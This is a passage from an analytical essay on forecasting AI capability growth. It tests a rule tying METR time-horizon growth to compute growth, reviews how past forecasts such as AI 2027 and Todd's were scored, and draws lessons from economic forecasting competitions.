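The first factor is the error from wrong inputs, and the second is the error from wrong strengths. They cancel exactly, so without other errors the forecaster would have scored perfectly despite two mistakes in the model. The last factor comes from measurement, because the evaluators changed the tasks. The remaining factor of 2.5 is due to missing or misdirected arrows, or to chance.

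The better elasticity has to come from separate evidence, such as an experiment. If the forecaster refits it to the outcome, a value of 1.77 reproduces the 40 hours exactly, and the comparison can't reveal an arrow missing from the model. The factors also depend on the order of the corrections. Correcting the elasticity first gives about 2.5 for strengths and 0.4 for inputs, so the forecaster should choose the order before seeing the results.

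Feedback from capability to compute complicates the first step. If compute grew faster than expected because AI systems were better than expected and brought in more revenue, putting the actual compute into the causal model hides its failure to predict that growth. The forecaster should then score the compute forecast too.

When a causal forecast is wrong, having also forecast the intermediate variables helps distinguish a missing causal link from chance. For example, if the model predicted software efficiency and the share of research done by AI, comparing those predictions with what happened can show which step failed. It is usually safer to score the forecast growth rate than the forecast level. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises the estimated time horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes their doubling time.

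Even a perfect forecasting record can't help us choose between causal structures if every input stayed on trend. But if compute growth slows to twofold a year for four years, model T forecasts a horizon of 1,160 hours and model C forecasts 108 hours. If the horizon then turns out to be 150 hours, that single result is several hundred times more likely under C than under T, assuming a typical random error of a factor of 1.8.

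### Did compute growth nearly double?

Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, which ties growth in the horizon to growth in research compute, is a good one to test. In their OpenAI data for 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. Kinniment and colleagues now report a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. If the rule holds, research compute should now be growing about tenfold a year too.

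Spending on compute has grown much more slowly than that. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold per year. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023.

A dollar also buys more operations each year. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the historical fall in the price of compute at around 30% a year. At that rate, fourfold growth in spending buys 5.7-fold growth in operations, and threefold buys 4.3-fold. The rule then gives these doubling times:

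| Growth of compute | Doubling time under the rule | Share of the speed-up explained |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, as in 2018–2025 | 7 months | |
| 4.3-fold, from OpenAI's spending | 5.7 months | A quarter |
| 5.7-fold, from Anthropic's spending | 4.8 months | Half |
| Tenfold, as the rule requires | 3.6 months | All |

These figures favor the rule because the money bought less compute than the table assumes. Compute rental prices rose 30% in four months early in 2026, according to Todd. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that, across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip sales surged in 2023, which may have helped the models of 2024 and 2025 after a lag, but that surge is a poor explanation for fast progress in late 2026.

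Spending also covers chips that serve customers, so research compute could have grown faster than the total. But for research compute to grow tenfold a year while Anthropic's total grew 5.7-fold, the research share would have to rise by a factor of about 1.76 every year. A share that began at 30% would reach 93% in two years and could not rise by that factor again.

The 2018–2025 figures count operations, so measuring recent compute by how much work chips can do when running AI agents would put the recent years on a different scale from the earlier ones. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Multiplying Anthropic's 5.7 by the ratio of these two gives tenfold, and with that figure the rule appears to pass.

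Measurements of the horizon have a similar problem, because METR has changed the tasks it uses. METR has also published a staff member's view that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. If the November revision also shortened the doubling time by a fifth, the doubling time on the older tasks would be about 4.5 months. The rule would then require compute to grow 6.3-fold a year, which is close to Anthropic's 5.7.

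That correction is probably too large. Even on the original 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days (3.6 months), compared with 196 days for the whole period from 2019, so the new tasks didn't create the acceleration. The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found didn't create it either, because horizons also grew quickly above that stretch. On the 228-task set, the horizon rose from an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), doubling every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence, though, and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to 12 hours.

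So the rule fails with the actual inputs, though perhaps by less than the headline figures suggest. Whitfill and colleagues had warned that their evidence covers only 2019 to 2025. What the failure means for a compute slowdown depends on where the extra growth comes from:

- If each unit of compute growth now has a larger effect, and keeps it, halving compute growth still halves horizon growth.
- If the extra growth comes from something that doesn't depend on compute, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by only about a third.
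- If it comes from training by trial and error, which began as a small part of the budget and could for a while grow much faster than the total, horizon growth will slow by itself once that part is large.

I think the third is the most likely explanation for 2024 and 2025, but the doubling time alone can't confirm it.

### What a change of pace reveals about its cause

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and all others, a quadratic, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

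A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the researchers tested the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. They fitted each curve to the early models only, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The separate lines predicted best on three of the measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML.

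This is good evidence that the pace changed, and the result held under four ways of preparing the data. The evidence about the shape of the change is weaker, because several accelerating curves scored nearly as well on each measure. Although the scoring used unseen data, the form of the winning curve relied partly on hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 would have proposed a separate line for reasoning models.

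The shape of the trend matters a great deal to a forecaster. A line that bends once suits a new training method that raised the pace once, while a quadratic suits feedback that keeps raising it. Suppose the pace doubles abruptly halfway through three years of data, with progress measured in years at the old pace. Over those three years, the best-fitting quadratic never differs from the true line by more than 0.14, or about seven weeks of progress at the old pace. Three years after the data end, the bent line has climbed 9 units since the midpoint and the quadratic more than 13.

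Comparing curves can help identify causes by dating the acceleration, which rules out inputs that carried on as before. But Epoch AI notes that three things changed within the same few months: developers let models use more computing power while answering, trained them more heavily by trial and error, and had them write out their reasoning. A curve fitted to dates and scores can't show how much each change contributed. The label "reasoning model" covers all three, so the researchers' statement that reasoning models drove the acceleration identifies a group of models without identifying the mechanism.

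Comparing the measures gives better evidence about the cause. If trial-and-error training on checkable problems caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up only where developers trained that way. If faster research in general was the cause, progress should have sped up nearly everywhere. WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers hadn't focused on, shows no acceleration. That slightly favours the first explanation. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

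### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

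| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026 | 100 billion by July 2026 |
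| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

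Todd sorted the forecasts by who made them rather than by method, so the scoring doesn't distinguish trend forecasts from causal ones. He explains his own errors mostly in terms of trends. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. A causal model might have helped if it had explained the faster pace, but one based on the growth of compute would have missed in the same direction.

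Individual forecasts provide only weak evidence. In January 2026, Cotra used the long-run doubling time to project a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought her forecast was much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her median, but they used different tasks. The forecast therefore went from looking clearly wrong to looking nearly right, and the change of tasks may explain part of that.

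The *AI 2027* scenario, which relied on feedback from AI to AI research, erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting 38 billion dollars for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about 65 billion. It looks far less accurate on practical work. Naam calculates that its implied time horizon at 80% success is 111 times what OpenAI found on its own staff's tasks, though those tasks differ in kind from METR's.

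These forecasts are only weak evidence that trends run too slow and feedback models too fast. Nearly all of them cover the same 18 months and the same acceleration, so dozens of misses are closer to one observation. The forecasters also answered different questions at different times. *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely scenario, and their median forecast was later.

The wrong method can also score well over a short period. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. For about 50 years, on average, someone who forecasts almost zero will have a better record than someone who forecasts 2%, and then a much worse one. People who forecast AI by extending trends are in a similar position between changes in AI methods.

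A fair comparison would ask trend forecasters and causal modellers the same questions on the same day and have both groups write down the inputs they expect. It would cover a period in which compute or staffing departed from its trend.

### Causal models and simple trends in other fields

Other fields have held contests like this for decades, and simple trends have done well in them. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of competitions since 1982. In the first, on 1,001 economic and business series, simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, did about as well as much more complicated ones. In the second, five forecasters could ask companies about anything that might affect their sales, such as a coming strike or price rise, but this helped them little or not at all.

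These competitions mostly compared ways of extending a series, so they are weak evidence about causal models. The fifth came closer to testing such models, because entrants forecasting Walmart's sales also had prices and a calendar of events. The best entrant beat the strongest simple benchmark by more than 20%. But a retailer knows its prices and the calendar in advance, while someone forecasting AI has to predict the supply of chips.

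*The Tourism Forecasting Competition* (2011), by George Athanasopoulos, Rob Hyndman and two colleagues, offers a more direct comparison. It found that methods using only the past values of each series forecast tourism data more accurately than models with explanatory variables.

In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading models of exchange rates, which relied on causes such as money supply and interest rates, by giving them the values those causes actually took. At horizons of up to a year, the models still did no better than assuming that the exchange rate would stay the same. The fault therefore lay in the causal links the models assumed or in the estimated strengths of those links. Scoring forecasts made with predicted inputs could not have shown this, because the errors might have come from the inputs.

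P. Geoffrey Allen and Robert Fildes were more optimistic in *Econometric Forecasting* (2001), a review of the evidence. They blamed the early failures of econometric models on builders who collected many causes but paid too little attention to how long each took to act. They advised keeping models simple and using theory to choose the causes, but thought theory was little help with the delays. For AI, the delays include the time between ordering chips and releasing a model trained on them, which many published forecasting models set to zero.

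Michael Clements and David Hendry explained why other forecasts can beat even a correct causal model. In *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) and related work, they traced the worst failures in economic forecasting to sudden shifts in the average level of a series. For example, a causal model might correctly describe a quantity that varies around 10 with a typical random error of 1, until the average jumps to 14 for a reason outside the model.

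| Method | Typical miss before the jump | Typical miss once it has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model with the old average | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| "The same as last time" | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The naive method makes one large error, at the jump, and then recovers, but the causal model keeps forecasting a return to 10 until somebody changes it. Forecasters can fix this by adding the latest error to the model's next forecast, a practice Lucas observed in the 1970s. The model then adapts as quickly as the naive method and still responds when one of its causes changes.

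Part of this applies to AI. The change around 2024 was a similar sudden shift, but in growth rather than level. The equivalent of predicting "the same as last time" is therefore predicting "the same growth as last year", and someone who used that rule would have adapted by 2025. Anyone who publishes a causal forecast of AI should score it against this simple rule and correct the model when its forecasts have repeatedly missed in the same direction.

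The contests scored predictions under ordinary conditions, mostly a few months to two years ahead, so they don't show that causal models are useless for AI. A trend forecast that is adjusted after each miss can't account for a chip shortage that everyone expects. A causal model that does worse on ordinary predictions may still correctly predict the effect of a cap on compute.

### Why old data can hardly test feedback

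Another difficulty for models of automated research is that AI contributed little to research in most of the years they are fitted to. Even in spring 2026, Todd estimated that AI was making overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI. AI use has recently been growing very quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by what the company's researchers would have paid at public prices. If use doubles every month, it was a sixty-fourth as high six months earlier.

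As a rough illustration, suppose AI made software progress 2% faster in 2024. Software efficiency would then have grown 5.16-fold that year instead of fivefold. With the elasticity of 0.454 from Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon would have been about 1.5% longer. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so no analysis of horizons could detect an effect this small.

A modeller can therefore fit the data from before 2025 equally well with no feedback, moderate feedback or feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth. A good fit to those years is no evidence for the feedback arrow, and a feedback bug could go unnoticed in the *AI 2027* model because it did not show in the model's main output for those years.

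Data from 2025 onwards include AI's effect on progress, but it is mixed with the effects of other inputs. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, while Tadepalli attributes much of it to the extra chips that researchers probably received. Later data will distinguish between the possible causal structures only if companies record these inputs.

Testing the forecast needn't take long. Suppose software efficiency is initially growing fivefold a year, and staff and chips are held constant. By the equation for the feedback threshold, software would be improving twice as fast after 15 months as at the start if the feedback were 0.25 above the threshold, and two thirds as fast if it were 0.25 below. Staff and chips won't stay constant, but a forecaster who registers both versions now can put in the actual figures for them in early 2028 and see which version comes closer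 to what happened.
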